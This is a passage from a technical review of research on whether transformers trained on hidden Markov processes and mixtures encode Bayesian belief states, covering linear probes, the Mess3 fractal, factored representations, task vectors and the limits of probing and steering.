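Their second task used a new HMM for every sequence, with five hidden states and five symbols. A header at the start of each sequence gave the HMM's rules, so the network had to infer the current state but not the source. After training on sequences of 20 symbols, a transformer had an average entropy error of 0.000075 bits. On sequences of 50 symbols, the error was 0.029 bits, with no sudden increase at position 20, which suggests that the network had learned an update it could keep applying past that point.

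Two things make the HMM result harder to interpret. Agarwal and colleagues describe the network's target as the next symbol in their theory but as the current hidden state in their experimental design. If the target was the hidden state, the network was trained directly to infer it, whereas a language model would have to learn that inference without being shown the states. Agarwal and colleagues also report an error of 0.049 bits for a second transformer of about the same size, which they trained for a comparison between architectures. This is more than 600 times the first transformer's error, so the near-perfect match depends heavily on the details of the set-up.

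*Bayesian Wind Tunnels for Model Selection* describes a later set of wind tunnels that does hide the type of source. Each mapping on 16 symbols is either a rotation, which shifts every symbol by the same amount, or an arbitrary one-to-one mapping. The weight that the network implicitly gives each type can be calculated from its outputs. In the two-coin mixture, for example, if a network gives heads a probability of 0.686 and the coins would give 0.8 and 0.5, the implied weight on the 0.8 coin is (0.686 − 0.5) / (0.8 − 0.5) = 0.62. For rotations, the implied weights differed from the exact posterior by 0.04 on average. These weights summarize the network's predictions, and the network need not contain them anywhere.

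Some networks in the same experiments clearly failed. When the researchers relabelled the symbols at random in each sequence and gave the key in a header, the entropy error was 1.28 bits, and enlarging the network from 2.8 million to 316 million parameters reduced it only to 1.17 bits. These networks had learned that no output occurs twice, but they never learned to recognise a rotation. The exact predictor minimises the training loss on every task, including this one, so the failure shows that training does not always reach the minimum.

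Comparing a network with several predictors can reveal what it has learned instead. Feder and Urbanke generated sequences in which each of 16 symbols stood for a pair of values from two independent chains, with a new hidden assignment of symbols to pairs every time. After 1,024 tokens, two-layer transformers lost 0.143 and 0.134 bits per token more than a predictor that knew the source. A Bayesian predictor that ignored the pairs lost 0.124 bits, so these networks had probably found little of the hidden structure. Eight-layer networks with more training lost 0.040 bits, close to the exact predictor's 0.038. (With enough training sources, some networks stop choosing among them and predict as if each sequence came from a new source.)

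Feder and Urbanke also checked whether networks make the same mistakes as the exact predictor on unfamiliar data. They trained transformers on pairs of chains with a fixed, known assignment, then shuffled the symbols so that the two chains no longer appeared independent. A predictor that kept assuming independence would keep incurring extra loss, however much text it saw. On the test sequences, the exact predictor for the training data lost an extra 2.299 bits per token, and the transformer lost an extra 2.309. Agreement on such a large error is stronger evidence than agreement on familiar sequences, where any accurate predictor would do equally well.

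### What a match leaves open

A close match at every position supports the weakest of the three claims about inference, that the network predicts as if it held the posterior. But excess loss is an average, so a small value can hide large errors in rare contexts. If a network's predictions diverge from the exact ones by 0.5 nats in 1% of contexts and are perfect elsewhere, the average is only 0.005 nats. Plotting individual sequences, as Agarwal and colleagues do, helps catch such errors.

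Feder and Urbanke caution that even a close match does not establish that the network computes a posterior. With two coins, for example, a network that updates a probability for each coin after every flip would produce the same outputs as one that counts heads and tails and converts the counts directly into a prediction.

Real networks differ in this way too. On the HMM task, Agarwal and colleagues found that Mamba, an architecture that carries a running state forward and has no attention, did somewhat better than a transformer of comparable size. *Predictive Coding Enhances Meta-RL To Achieve Interpretable Bayes-Optimal Belief Representation* (2025) cites an earlier study in which networks trained by reinforcement learning converged to the Bayes-optimal policy, although their internal states deviated from the minimal beliefs that an optimal agent needs. *The price of knowing how a network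 computes* (2026) proves that every recurrent network has a counterpart without recurrence that behaves identically up to any chosen sequence length, so no test of outputs within that length can distinguish the two. In the paper's example, recording a single internal unit gave odds of 20 to 1 for the correct network after about 17 trials.

Accurate prediction limits what a network can forget. An observer who is certain that the zero-one-random process has reached its random step and an observer who is certain that the fair coin is active both give the next token even odds, but only the first can predict the two tokens after that. A recurrent network sees each token once, so it has to carry this difference forward in its state. A transformer can look back at all earlier tokens, so in principle it could compute each prediction from them without holding the full belief at any one position. Testing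 whether it holds the full belief requires examining its activations.

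## Reading hidden-state beliefs from a model's activations

Shai and colleagues looked for beliefs by fitting linear probes to the activations of transformers trained on one HMM at a time, where an observer is uncertain about the hidden state but not about which source is active. The procedure has four steps:

1. Run the trained network on every possible context and record the activation vector $h$ at a chosen layer and position.
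2. Calculate the true belief $\eta$ for each context with the update rule given earlier.
3. Find the matrix $W$ and offset $c$ that minimise the sum of $\|\eta - (Wh + c)\|^2$ over the contexts.
4. Apply the fitted map to contexts left out of step 3 and compare its outputs with the true beliefs.

The transformers had four layers, 64-dimensional activations and a window of ten tokens. With a vocabulary of three tokens, there are 88,572 contexts of one to ten tokens, few enough to use them all. For an HMM with three states, the map only has to predict two probabilities, since the third follows from them, so it has 130 fitted parameters (two rows of 64 weights and two offsets). This is far too few to memorise the answers. The method doesn't force the outputs to be valid probabilities, so they match the correct beliefs only if the activations contain that information in linear form.

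Step 2 requires choosing an HMM, because infinitely many HMMs generate the same sequences and the network receives only the sequences. Shai and colleagues expect a network to encode beliefs over the states of the smallest of these HMMs.

Researchers usually score a probe by its mean squared error or by $R^2$, the share of the variance in the true beliefs that the probe accounts for. A probe that always predicts the average belief has an $R^2$ of 0, and a perfect probe has an $R^2$ of 1.

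### Mess3 and its fractal

The main experiment used Mess3, the process that Ray and colleagues later mixed in two versions. Its three hidden states are called A, B and C, and so are its three tokens. At each step the process stays in its current state with probability 0.9 and moves to each of the others with probability 0.05. It then emits the token that matches its new state with probability 0.85 and each of the other tokens with probability 0.075. The matrix for token A is therefore the product

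$$T^{(A)} = \begin{pmatrix} 0.9 & 0.05 & 0.05 \\ 0.05 & 0.9 & 0.05 \\ 0.05 & 0.05 & 0.9 \end{pmatrix} \begin{pmatrix} 0.85 & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 0.075 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 0.075 \end{pmatrix}$$

The first factor holds the probabilities of moving between states, and the second holds the probability of emitting an A in each new state. The top-left entry of the product, for example, is 0.9 × 0.85, the probability that a process in state A stays there and emits an A. The matrices for tokens B and C have the same form with the letters swapped. Each token is in effect a noisy reading of the state, so an observer is never quite certain of it:

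| Tokens so far | State A | State B | State C | Probability that the next token is A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| A | 0.850 | 0.075 | 0.075 | 0.674 |
| A, B | 0.355 | 0.593 | 0.052 | 0.348 |
| B, A, A | 0.934 | 0.052 | 0.014 | 0.729 |
| A, A, A | 0.988 | 0.006 | 0.006 | 0.765 |

Each belief is a point in a triangle, the simplex for three states, whose corners represent certainty that the state is A, B or C. Each token acts as a function on the triangle. The function for token A squeezes the whole triangle into a smaller, distorted one in which state A has a probability of at least 0.37, and the functions for tokens B and C do the same for states B and C.

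After the first token, each of an observer's beliefs comes from applying one of these three functions to the previous belief. In the long run, the set of reachable beliefs is therefore a fractal made of three distorted copies of itself, each containing three smaller copies, and so on. The Sierpinski triangle is built the same way, except that its functions shrink the triangle without distorting it. The latest token determines which large copy the belief falls in, the token before it determines which smaller copy within that one, and older tokens determine ever finer detail. The last two rows of the table differ only in the token three places back, which changes the probability of state A by about 0.05.

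Not every HMM produces a fractal. Riechers, one of the researchers, gave Filan a general rule in the 2024 interview *Adam Shai and Paul Riechers on Computational Mechanics*. If the current state and the emitted token always determine the next state in the smallest HMM for a process, there is no fractal; otherwise there usually is. The zero-one-random process meets this condition and has only seven reachable beliefs. Mess3 doesn't meet it, because it can start in state A, emit an A and end up in any of the three states.

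### Finding the fractal in the residual stream

Shai and colleagues fitted the map to the last layer's activations and plotted its outputs in the triangle. The points formed a slightly blurred copy of the predicted fractal. The mean squared error was 0.0004, so a probability was typically off by roughly 0.02. That is small enough to tell the last two rows of the table apart, but it would obscure finer differences.

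The researchers repeated the analysis at several points in training to check that the fractal did not come from the architecture or the random starting parameters. The fractal emerged gradually, and the probe's error fell together with the prediction loss. To check for overfitting, they fitted the map on 20% of the contexts and tested it on the other 80%, and the error was about the same.

The third control addresses the worry that 64-dimensional data can be projected into almost any shape. The researchers kept the same set of true beliefs but shuffled which context each one was paired with. The targets still formed a fractal, but the fitted map now sent every context to the centre of the triangle, which is the best constant guess. The fractal therefore appears only when each context is paired with its own belief.

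*Structure and Scale in Simplicial Sequence Modelling* repeated the experiment with 16 transformers and ten times as much training. Prediction loss and probe error both kept falling, each roughly as a power of the number of training steps. The paper treats this as a correlation, since it didn't test whether better beliefs cause better predictions.

One transformer trained for 100 million steps, a hundred times as long as the original. Its probe error stopped falling somewhere after 10 million steps, rose again and seemed to level off. If training brought the activations ever closer to the exact beliefs, the error should have kept falling. The paper's suggested explanation is that a transformer of finite size can't express the exact belief, so its activations settle at a nearby point. Suppose the activations $\gamma$ approach a point $\alpha$, while the exact encoding is at $\alpha + \delta$.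 The squared error is then

$$\|\gamma - \alpha\|^2 - 2(\gamma - \alpha)\cdot\delta + \|\delta\|^2$$

Early in training, the first term dominates and the error falls. If the path to $\alpha$ passes close to the exact encoding, the error dips there, then rises to its final value of $\|\delta\|^2$. This simple model reproduces the shape of the curve but does not fit the measured values. The result still supports describing such networks as encoding approximately Bayesian beliefs.

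A probe can also score well on a network that has learned only part of the process. In *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text*, the hidden variable keeps its value for about 20 tokens on average. The exact belief can be computed because the larger model that wrote the text gives each token's probability under each of the eight states. Probes for this belief reached an $R^2$ of 0.49 on the network trained on this text and 0.41 on the control network, which had never been trained on the ring. Most of the score therefore came from recognising the state in recent text, and only about 0.08 from knowing how the variable moves. On the tokens before the variable's first move, where that knowledge doesn't help, the two networks scored the same.

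### Beliefs or just predictions?

The correct beliefs about the hidden state of Mess3 form a fractal, so any system that tracks that state will pass through the same set of beliefs. One can therefore object that finding the fractal in a transformer shows little more than that the transformer predicts well.

For Mess3 this objection has some force, because the belief follows directly from the next-token prediction. The matrices above give

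$$P(\text{next token is A}) = 0.114 + 0.659\,\eta_A$$

and the same formula holds for B and C. Anyone who knows the three next-token probabilities can solve for the belief. A transformer that predicts Mess3 accurately must therefore contain the information in its last layer, if only in the form of its predictions.

Shai and colleagues reply that the information did not have to be *linearly* encoded. They cite a transformer whose weights Rick Goldstein set by hand. It predicts another process perfectly, but its activations do not encode the beliefs linearly. So a linear probe could have failed on a trained network, even one that predicted perfectly.

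Apart from a normalisation step, a transformer's last layer is linearly related to the logarithms of the next-token probabilities. In Mess3, taking logarithms bends the triangle of beliefs. When the belief is split evenly between A and B, the log-odds of token A against token C are 1.36, but they would be 0.96 if log-odds were a linear function of the belief. A linear probe would therefore recover a visibly distorted fractal from a network that stored only its log-probabilities.

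The reply shows that the experiment could have failed, but not why it succeeded. Shai told Filan that he had no good explanation for the linearity. Computational mechanics, the branch of physics behind the experiment, implies that the beliefs should be somewhere in the network but doesn't specify where or how they are represented.

### A process that separates beliefs from predictions

A stronger answer to the objection comes from a process in which different beliefs lead to the same next-token prediction. The random-random-XOR process (RRXOR) emits two random bits, then a third bit that is 0 if the first two were equal and 1 if they differed, and repeats. Its smallest HMM has five states, and an observer can reach 36 different beliefs.

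Suppose one observer knows that the process has just emitted a 0 as its first random bit, and another knows that it has just emitted a 1. Both should assign equal probability to 0 and 1 for the next token. But in the first case the next two tokens must be equal (00 or 11), and in the second they must differ (01 or 10).

Shai and colleagues tested whether their transformer kept such distinctions. For every pair of the 36 beliefs, they calculated the distance between the true beliefs, the distance between the correct next-token predictions, and the distance between the corresponding points in the transformer's representation. The representation distances matched the belief distances with an $R^2$ of 0.95, but the prediction distances with only 0.31. For Mess3, both matched well, as expected when each can be calculated from the other.

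The comparison somewhat favours beliefs, because the researchers found the representation by fitting a linear map from the activations to the beliefs. But such a map can't recover distinctions that the activations lack, and a network that encoded only next-token predictions would have merged many of the 36 points.

No single layer contained the whole belief. The probe worked only when the researchers joined the activations from all the layers into one vector. In Filan's interview, Shai explained why the last layer doesn't need the whole belief. That layer only has to produce the next-token probabilities, and no later position can read from it through attention, so any distinction that doesn't affect the next token is useless there. Riechers added that this doesn't explain why the network removes the information, since nothing prevents it from remaining.

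Concatenating the layers makes a probe more flexible, and RRXOR has fewer contexts than Mess3 to test it on. RRXOR permits only 1,046 different contexts of up to ten tokens, while four layers give 256 activations per context. With that many inputs, a linear map would explain about a quarter of the variance even if the activations were random noise. An $R^2$ of 0.95 is well above that, but a held-out test matters more for RRXOR than for Mess3.

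The result also affects how to interpret failed probes. A researcher who probed each layer of this transformer separately would have wrongly concluded that it did not represent the full belief about the hidden state, because that belief was represented across the layers together.

Shai and colleagues state that they established that the network encodes beliefs, but did not test whether it uses this encoding to carry out Bayesian updates. Two separate questions are how the layers compute the belief and whether changing the encoded belief would change the predictions.

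### Several hidden factors at once

Mess3 and RRXOR have so few states that a belief over them fits easily into 64 dimensions. The number of hidden states behind ordinary text would far exceed the number of dimensions in any residual stream, so a large model can't hold a probability for every state and would have to compress its beliefs somehow.

One possibility is to break the hidden state into parts. Suppose a process has two factors with two states each. A joint belief gives a probability to each of the four combinations, which takes three numbers because the four must add up to one. But if the factors are independent, two numbers are enough. For example, if the first factor has probability 0.8 of being in its first state and the second has probability 0.6, the four joint probabilities are the products 0.48, 0.32, 0.12 and 0.08. In general, if factor $n$ has $d_n$ states, a joint belief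 needs $\prod_n d_n - 1$ dimensions, and separate beliefs need $\sum_n (d_n - 1)$.

In *Transformers learn factored representations*, Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026) tested whether a transformer learns one joint belief about several processes or a separate belief about each. They ran five processes in parallel and combined their outputs at each step into a single token. Three of the processes were Mess3 and two were Bloch Walks, which no finite HMM can generate but a three-dimensional state can describe exactly. The transformer received each of the 3 × 3 × 3 × 4 × 4 = 432 possible tokens only as a number, with no indication that it stood for five outputs. A joint belief varies in $3^5 - 1 = 242$ dimensions, while five separate beliefs need only 5 × 2 = 10.

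A linear probe recovered the belief about every factor. This alone doesn't show that the network represents the beliefs separately, because a linear probe could also recover them from a joint belief by adding up its entries. To measure how many dimensions the activations occupied, the researchers used principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which the data vary most, and counted the directions needed to account for 95% of the variance. The joint belief would need 135 directions, and the separate beliefs would need 10.

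They trained transformers in three regimes:

| Relation between the factors | Are separate beliefs enough? | Dimensions for 95% of the variance |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | Yes | About 11 |
| A chain, in which each factor's rules depend on the output of the one before | Yes | About 10 |
| Independent, but noise sometimes replaces the whole token | No | About 10 early in training, then more as noise increases |

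In the first regime, the activations needed about 100 dimensions before training and 11 after. The main transformer's width of 120 was too small to hold a full joint belief, but a transformer with a width of 480 also tended to use the separate form.

The researchers also checked whether the five beliefs occupied different parts of the residual stream. For each factor, they varied its outputs while holding the other four fixed, and counted the dimensions along which the activations varied. The five counts added up to 14, while the activations for all the data spanned 12 dimensions. The two totals would be equal if the factors shared no directions, so the subspaces overlapped only slightly.

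Part of the result for independent factors follows from the prediction task itself. When factors are independent, a token's log-probability is a sum of five terms, one for each output, so the last layer needs at most 2 + 2 + 2 + 3 + 3 = 12 dimensions to produce all the next-token predictions. The chain is a better test. There, the probability of one factor's output depends on another's, so the log-probability is no longer a sum of single-output terms, yet the activations still occupied about ten dimensions. Separate beliefs remain sufficient because the token reveals all five outputs, which allows each belief to be updated without using the others.

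### Separate beliefs where they lose accuracy

In the third regime, a random token replaced the real one with probability $\varepsilon$. A token that would be very unlikely under one factor is probably noise, in which case it carries no information about the other four factors either. The correct belief about each factor therefore depends on the beliefs about the others, and a network that tracks the factors separately predicts less well than it could.

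Shai and colleagues tried noise levels up to $\varepsilon = 0.5$. At every level, the activations first collapsed to about ten dimensions within a few hundred training steps. They stayed there when there was little noise, but with more noise they later spread into additional dimensions as the loss continued to fall. So the transformers could learn the correlations, but only after learning separate beliefs.

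The researchers conclude that transformers have an inductive bias towards separate beliefs, meaning that the architecture and training method favour them even when they are somewhat less accurate. But networks may learn separate beliefs first simply because these provide most of the available reduction in loss, and training usually makes the largest gains first. A network could then pass through this stage without being biased towards it. The 95% threshold could also miss some correlations that a network might encode in directions with little variance.

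The results for recurrent networks were similar but less consistent. Small networks closely matched the transformers, while larger ones spread the variance more smoothly over many dimensions.

### A speaker with several attributes

Simplex, the research organisation that Shai and Riechers founded, suggests thinking of the sources in a mixture as personas. But speakers combine attributes such as formality, expertise and mood. Five attributes with three values each give 243 possible speakers, as many combinations as in the five-factor experiment. If large models encode attributes as these small transformers encode factors, they may represent a belief about each attribute without representing a probability for any complete persona.

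These separate beliefs determine a persona posterior only if the attributes are independent given the text. Suppose that 40% of writers are formal experts, 40% are casual novices, 10% are formal novices, and 10% are casual experts. Before reading anything, an observer should give "formal" and "expert" a probability of 0.5 each, which leaves 0.5 for "novice". Multiplying the probabilities of "formal" and "novice" gives 0.25 for formal novices, but the correct figure is 0.10. An observer who used the product would overestimate the probability of a phrase that only formal novices use by a factor of 2.5.

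In the five-factor experiments, the hidden states keep changing, which tends to remove any initial correlation between the factors. A speaker's expertise rarely changes halfway through a text. If each word gives separate evidence about formality and about expertise, Bayes' rule multiplies the probabilities of both kinds of formal writer by one number and those of both kinds of expert by another. The ratio

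$$\frac{P(\text{formal expert}) \times P(\text{casual novice})}{P(\text{formal novice}) \times P(\text{casual expert})}$$

starts at 16 and stays there, because the multipliers cancel. The correlation therefore continues to matter until the text has settled at least one of the attributes.

Separate probes for formality and expertise could not reveal whether a model had learned this correlation. At the start of a text, both would give 0.5, as they would if all four kinds of writer were equally common. Detecting the correlation requires a probe for the probabilities of the four combinations, or a test of whether evidence of formality alone raises the model's estimate of expertise, from 0.5 to 0.8 in this example.

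## Reading which source is active, and testing that the model uses it

As derived earlier, the correct belief in a mixture is a weight for each source times a belief within that source. Ray and colleagues worked out the geometry this product should produce in a network's activations, then trained a transformer and looked for it.

### Two Mess3 sources and a pair of cones

For their mixture of two Mess3 processes, the full belief has six entries, three for each source:

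$$\eta = (w_1 b_1,\; w_2 b_2)$$

Suppose source 1 has weight 0.8 and the belief within it is (0.85, 0.075, 0.075), while source 2 has weight 0.2 and the belief within it is (0.6, 0.2, 0.2). The six entries are then 0.68, 0.06 and 0.06 for source 1 and 0.12, 0.04 and 0.04 for source 2.

The three entries for source 1 add up to $w_1$, so plotting them in three dimensions gives the familiar triangle of beliefs, scaled by $w_1$. The triangle is full size when source 1 is certain and shrinks to a point when the tokens rule source 1 out. Together, the triangles of every size form a cone with flat sides. The entries for source 2 form a second cone. Since the weights add up to one, the triangle in one cone grows as the triangle in the other shrinks. Both cones should be filled with fractal patterns because Mess3's beliefs form a fractal.

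Ray and colleagues trained a four-layer transformer on this mixture, then fitted a linear map from the activations after the third layer to the six entries. On held-out contexts, the map had an $R^2$ of about 0.985, and its outputs formed the two predicted cones. The same procedure on an untrained network gave an $R^2$ of about 0.45. This score is well above zero probably because even random weights pass forward some information about recent tokens, which reveal a lot about the state of a Mess3 process.

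The next-token prediction doesn't determine the belief, as it would for a single Mess3 process, because the belief's six entries add up to one and can vary in five dimensions, while a prediction over three tokens can vary in only two. The trained network therefore kept distinctions that affect only tokens after the next one, as happened with the RRXOR process.

Two further observations fit the theory. During training, the map's error in every layer after the first fell along with the excess loss. In contexts that left little doubt about the source, the activations varied in fewer dimensions, as expected if one of the cones has collapsed to its tip.

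The geometry was cleanest when the network started from small random weights. Ray and colleagues drew them with a standard deviation of 0.02, below their software's default. They suggest that small weights may put the network in the "rich" regime, where training builds new features, rather than the "lazy" regime, where it mostly recombines the network's initial random features. If so, a network could predict the same mixture well but have messier cones, or none that a linear map can find.

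### The same information without cones

Ray and colleagues point out that a network could encode the same belief differently, by storing the belief within each source at full size and the source weights separately. For two Mess3 sources, this again takes five dimensions, two for each within-source belief and one for the weights.

Their prediction of cones assumes that each token changes the representation linearly, apart from rescaling, and that the network reads the next-token probabilities linearly from the representation. Cones suit a linear readout because the probability of the next token is a linear function of the products $w_1 b_1$ and $w_2 b_2$. A network that stored the weights separately would have to compute these products before it could predict.

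A linear probe can distinguish the two encodings to some extent, because a linear map cannot multiply. Late in a sequence, $w_1$ is usually close to 0 or 1. If the belief in one state has mean ⅓ and standard deviation 0.3, and is independent of $w_1$, a linear map from the separately stored numbers explains at most about 70% of the variance in their product. An $R^2$ of 0.985 is therefore evidence that the network encodes the products themselves, though it may also encode the separate quantities.

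### Task vectors for dice, regression and Markov chains

Ray and colleagues fitted their map to the correct beliefs. Yan and colleagues instead calculated an average activation for each source and expressed every other activation as a mixture of those averages. They used the correct posterior only to check the mixing coefficients.

They trained transformers on three kinds of mixture, each with three equally likely sources:

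- **Dice.** Each source is a six-sided die with its own random biases.
- **Linear regression.** Each source is a list of six hidden weights. The sequence alternates between an input $x$, a list of six random numbers, and an output $y$, which is the weighted sum of those numbers plus noise.
- **Markov chains.** Each source is a 6 × 6 table with the probability of each token after each other token.

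In all three, the current token and the active source determine the distribution of the next token. A well-trained network's activation should therefore come to depend on little else. Yan and colleagues divide this expectation into four properties, P0 to P3. Below, $h_t$ is the activation after $t$ tokens at a given layer, $\mu_t$ is its average over all sequences, $z$ is the active source and $s_t$ is the current token.

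P0, long-context stability, means that once the context is long, the source and the current token fix the activation almost completely. If $\mu_{t,z,s_t}$ is the average activation for a given source and token, then

$$h_t = \mu_{t,z,s_t} + \varepsilon_t, \qquad \mathbb{E}\,\|\varepsilon_t\|^2 \to 0 \text{ as } t \to \infty$$

P1, long-context decoupling, adds that the source and the token make separate contributions. The contribution of source $k$ is its task vector (Yan and colleagues call sources "tasks"):

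$$\theta_k = \lim_{t\to\infty}\big(\mathbb{E}[h_t \mid z = k] - \mu_t\big), \qquad h_t \approx \mu_t + \theta_z + \nu_{s_t}$$

Here $\nu_{s_t}$ is a vector that depends only on the current token. The task vectors sum to zero, so when there are three, they form the corners of a triangle centred on the average activation.

P2, finite-context interpolation, covers the period before the source is clear. It places the activation inside the triangle, at a weighted average of the corners:

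$$h_t \approx \mu_t + \sum_k \beta_{t,k}\,\theta_k + \nu_{s_t}, \qquad \beta_{t,k} \ge 0, \quad \sum_k \beta_{t,k} = 1$$

An average of this kind, with nonnegative weights that add up to one, is called a convex combination. P2 allows any such weights. P3, Bayesian posterior alignment, requires them to match the posterior:

$$\beta_{t,k} \approx P(z = k \mid s_1, \dots, s_t)$$

With no evidence, the activation should lie at the centre of the triangle. As evidence for one source accumulates, the activation should move to that source's corner. P3 implies P2. When the posterior is concentrated on one source, P3 also implies P1, which implies P0.

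### How well the properties held

At the end of the context, the source and the current token explained nearly all the variance in the activations. Across the layers that Yan and colleagues list, the unexplained share was at most 2.5% for dice, 7.1% for Markov chains and 8.4% for regression. This supports P0.

To test P1, they measured the share of explained variance due to interaction, meaning effects of particular source–token pairs that the sum of a source vector and a token vector can't capture. For dice, the share never exceeded 1.3%. For Markov chains, it stayed below 2% in the first three layers, then rose to 12.5%, 42% and 51% in the last three. For comparison, if a network gave each of the 18 source–token pairs its own independent direction of equal size, the share would be 10/17, or 59%.

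The low interaction in the early and middle layers resembles the encoding without cones. In a mixture of Markov chains, the hidden state is the current token, and those layers add a vector for the token to a vector for the source weights. A cone encoding would multiply the two, which would show up as interaction. So cones are not necessarily the standard way transformers represent sources.

P2 fitted closely in most layers and positions, with an $R^2$ near 1. The fit was worse at the first few positions, and for regression and Markov chains it was also worse in the late layers. In the last two layers for Markov chains, $R^2$ levelled off at 0.60 and 0.52.

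The likely reason is that late layers turn the belief into a prediction. For a Markov chain, the prediction depends on the combination of source and current token. One source might usually follow a 1 with a 2 and a 3 with a 5, while another usually follows a 1 with a 5 and a 3 with a 2. No sum of a source vector and a token vector can express that pattern. For dice, the current token has no effect on the next one, which would explain why the additive form held through the last layer.

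Yan and colleagues tested this explanation by predicting the Markov-chain activations from the source label, the current token and the network's output scores for the next token. Together these explained 92% to 97% of the variance at every layer. The output scores added little in the first two layers, but by the last layer they explained 86% of the variance that the other two left unexplained. The source label explained about 70% of the variance left by the other two predictors in the third and fourth layers, and 42% in the last. Source information is therefore easiest to isolate in the middle of the network.

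The coefficients' agreement with the posterior is the most informative result. In the fourth layer of the six-layer Markov-chain network, the source with the largest coefficient also had the largest posterior probability at essentially every position tested. A regression of the posterior on the coefficients had a held-out $R^2$ of 0.98, compared with 0.16 for random vectors of the same length. Yan and colleagues calculated the task vectors from the end of the context, where the source is already clear, so nothing in the procedure pushed the coefficients towards the correct posterior at intermediate positions.

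They also checked whether the result depended on source labels. They grouped activations by current token, found the main directions of variation within each group, and used a clustering algorithm to sort the sequences into three clusters. Every cluster contained sequences from a single source, and the resulting vectors worked as well as the labelled averages.

The interpolation fit is weaker evidence on its own. Replacing the source vectors with random ones still gave an $R^2$ of 0.58 for P2 in the same fourth layer, presumably because the average activation and the token vectors explain much of the variance whichever vectors are used for the sources. The values of 0.60 and 0.52 in the last two layers are therefore little evidence about whether those layers interpolate. But the coefficients tracked the posterior even more closely in late layers than in middle ones. The two findings are compatible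 because a layer can represent the posterior accurately in one plane while most of its activity lies outside that plane.

### Why a high $R^2$ does not show that training created a belief

A probe can succeed because the information was already easy to extract from the input. *Markovian Circuit Tracing* (Abdullah X, 2026) tested this with two-layer transformers trained on HMMs with four hidden states and six tokens. In the three versions of the HMM, the tokens revealed the state clearly, moderately or barely at all. Every network came within 0.02 nats per token of the lowest possible loss. Linear probes for the belief state had an $R^2$ of 0.93, 0.85 and 0.78, respectively, on held-out sequences.

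Probes on an untrained network of the same design did about as well, so these scores are weak evidence of learned beliefs. With moderately informative tokens, for example, the average divergence between the probe's output and the correct belief was 0.0246 nats for the trained network and 0.0247 for the untrained one. A probe given only the last four tokens, with no network, did better than both, at 0.0114. The belief about a state that changes every few steps depends mostly on recent tokens, and a linear map can recover much of it directly from those tokens.

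This is why Ray and colleagues' comparison with an untrained network matters as much as the 0.985. A belief about the source is also harder to recover from a short window than a belief about a rapidly changing state. With two coins, the hundredth flip counts no more than the first, so four flips out of a hundred carry only a small part of the evidence. A probe for source weights can therefore do well late in a sequence only if the activations summarise a long context.

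One intervention showed that the predictions of X's trained network depended on the state, although the belief probe had failed to distinguish this network from an untrained one. X replaced the activation at one position with an activation from another sequence. When the tokens were clearly informative, activations from a different state changed the output by 0.236 nats on average, compared with 0.009 for activations from the same state.

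Another test used the average activation for a chosen state and compared the new prediction with that state's true token probabilities:

| How informative the tokens are | No change | Average for the right state | Average for a wrong state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clearly | 0.785 | 0.323 | 0.938 |
| Moderately | 0.385 | 0.188 | 0.394 |
| Barely | 0.0393 | 0.0223 | 0.0228 |

The numbers are divergences in nats, so lower is better. In the last row, inserting the right state's average nearly halved the divergence, but inserting a wrong state's average reduced it by almost the same amount. The improvement therefore hardly depended on which state the experimenter chose.

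### Accurate probes along directions the network ignores

Even if training created the information, the probe may find it in a part of the activation that doesn't affect the output. *Pretty Linear Liars* (Emneby, Yocum and Allen, 2026) demonstrated this on the Mess3 transformer in which Shai and colleagues had found the fractal.

They compared two ways of fitting a linear probe. Ordinary least squares minimises the squared error and nothing else. Ridge regression adds a penalty on large weights, whose strength is a number $\lambda$. The activations have a set of uncorrelated principal directions, and the probe's weight on each one is

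$$\text{weight} = \frac{c}{\sigma^2 + \lambda/n}$$

where $c$ is the covariance between the target and the activation along that direction, $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the activation along it, and $n$ is the number of contexts. Ordinary least squares is the case $\lambda = 0$.

Without the penalty, a direction in which the activations hardly vary can receive a large weight. Suppose the target has variance 1. One direction has variance 1 and covariance 0.5 with the target, so it receives a weight of 0.5 and explains 25% of the target's variance. A second has variance 0.000001 and covariance 0.00001, so it receives a weight of 10 but explains only 0.01%. Setting $\lambda/n = 0.001$ barely changes the first weight and reduces the second to 0.01.

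The large weight causes a problem only when the experimenter tries to change the belief, not when they just read it. The smallest change in activation that shifts the probe's reading is almost entirely along the heavily weighted direction. A tiny change in that direction produces the desired probe reading but leaves the network's output the same.

On the Mess3 network, the ordinary least-squares probe had about 92% of its squared weight on a single direction with almost no variance. It was the most accurate probe, with a mean squared error of 0.00009 against 0.004 for the ridge probe, but steering the network through it had almost no effect. After steering, the squared difference between the network's predictions and those implied by the chosen beliefs was 0.214, compared with 0.002 for the ridge probe.

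Testing on held-out contexts would not have exposed the problem. On an 80/20 split, the ordinary probe was still more than ten times as accurate as the ridge probe, but useless for steering. Emneby and colleagues therefore chose $\lambda$ by how well steering worked. They also searched for the most effective directions without a probe, by directly optimising the results of interventions. The plane they found was within 29 degrees of the ridge probe's plane and nearly perpendicular to the ordinary probe's. Probes for people's birth years in Llama-2-7B, a pretrained language model, showed the same pattern.

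The network uses information about the hidden state, but not along the directions that recover it most accurately. Both methods that steered well produced a visibly distorted copy of the triangle of beliefs. This may be because Emneby and colleagues intervened just before the step that turns activations into next-token probabilities. At that point only the log-probabilities matter for the output, and these are a nonlinear function of the belief. Earlier layers could still use the undistorted belief, which this experiment did not test.

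Ray and colleagues report no intervention on their two-source network, so their cones show that the source weights are readable, not that the network uses them in that form. Task vectors are less prone to this failure. As $\lambda$ grows, the ridge weights become proportional to just the covariance between the activations and a source's label, which is proportional to that source's task vector. A task vector therefore never gains weight in a direction merely because the activations hardly vary there. But this doesn't guarantee that the network uses the task vector.

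### Information that stays after its use ends

A network can also keep a belief even when a particular decision no longer depends on it. Li, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Erased, Rerouted, or Rescaled?*, pre-trained small transformers on HMMs whose hidden state had two parts. They then fine-tuned the networks to choose a token, where a correct choice depended on only one of the two parts.

To measure use without a probe, they ran each network on pairs of contexts that supported the same belief about the relevant part but different beliefs about the irrelevant part. If the network's choice differed between the two contexts, the irrelevant part was affecting it. After fine-tuning on examples of correct choices, the aspects of the irrelevant part that matter for the next token were 98% as decodable as before, but the irrelevant part's effect on the choice had fallen to 15% of its earlier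 level. The network's next-token predictions still depended on the irrelevant part.

Saying that "the network uses the belief" is therefore incomplete without saying for which output. A probe would have shown almost no change in this network, but someone who looked only at the fine-tuned choices might have concluded that the information was gone.

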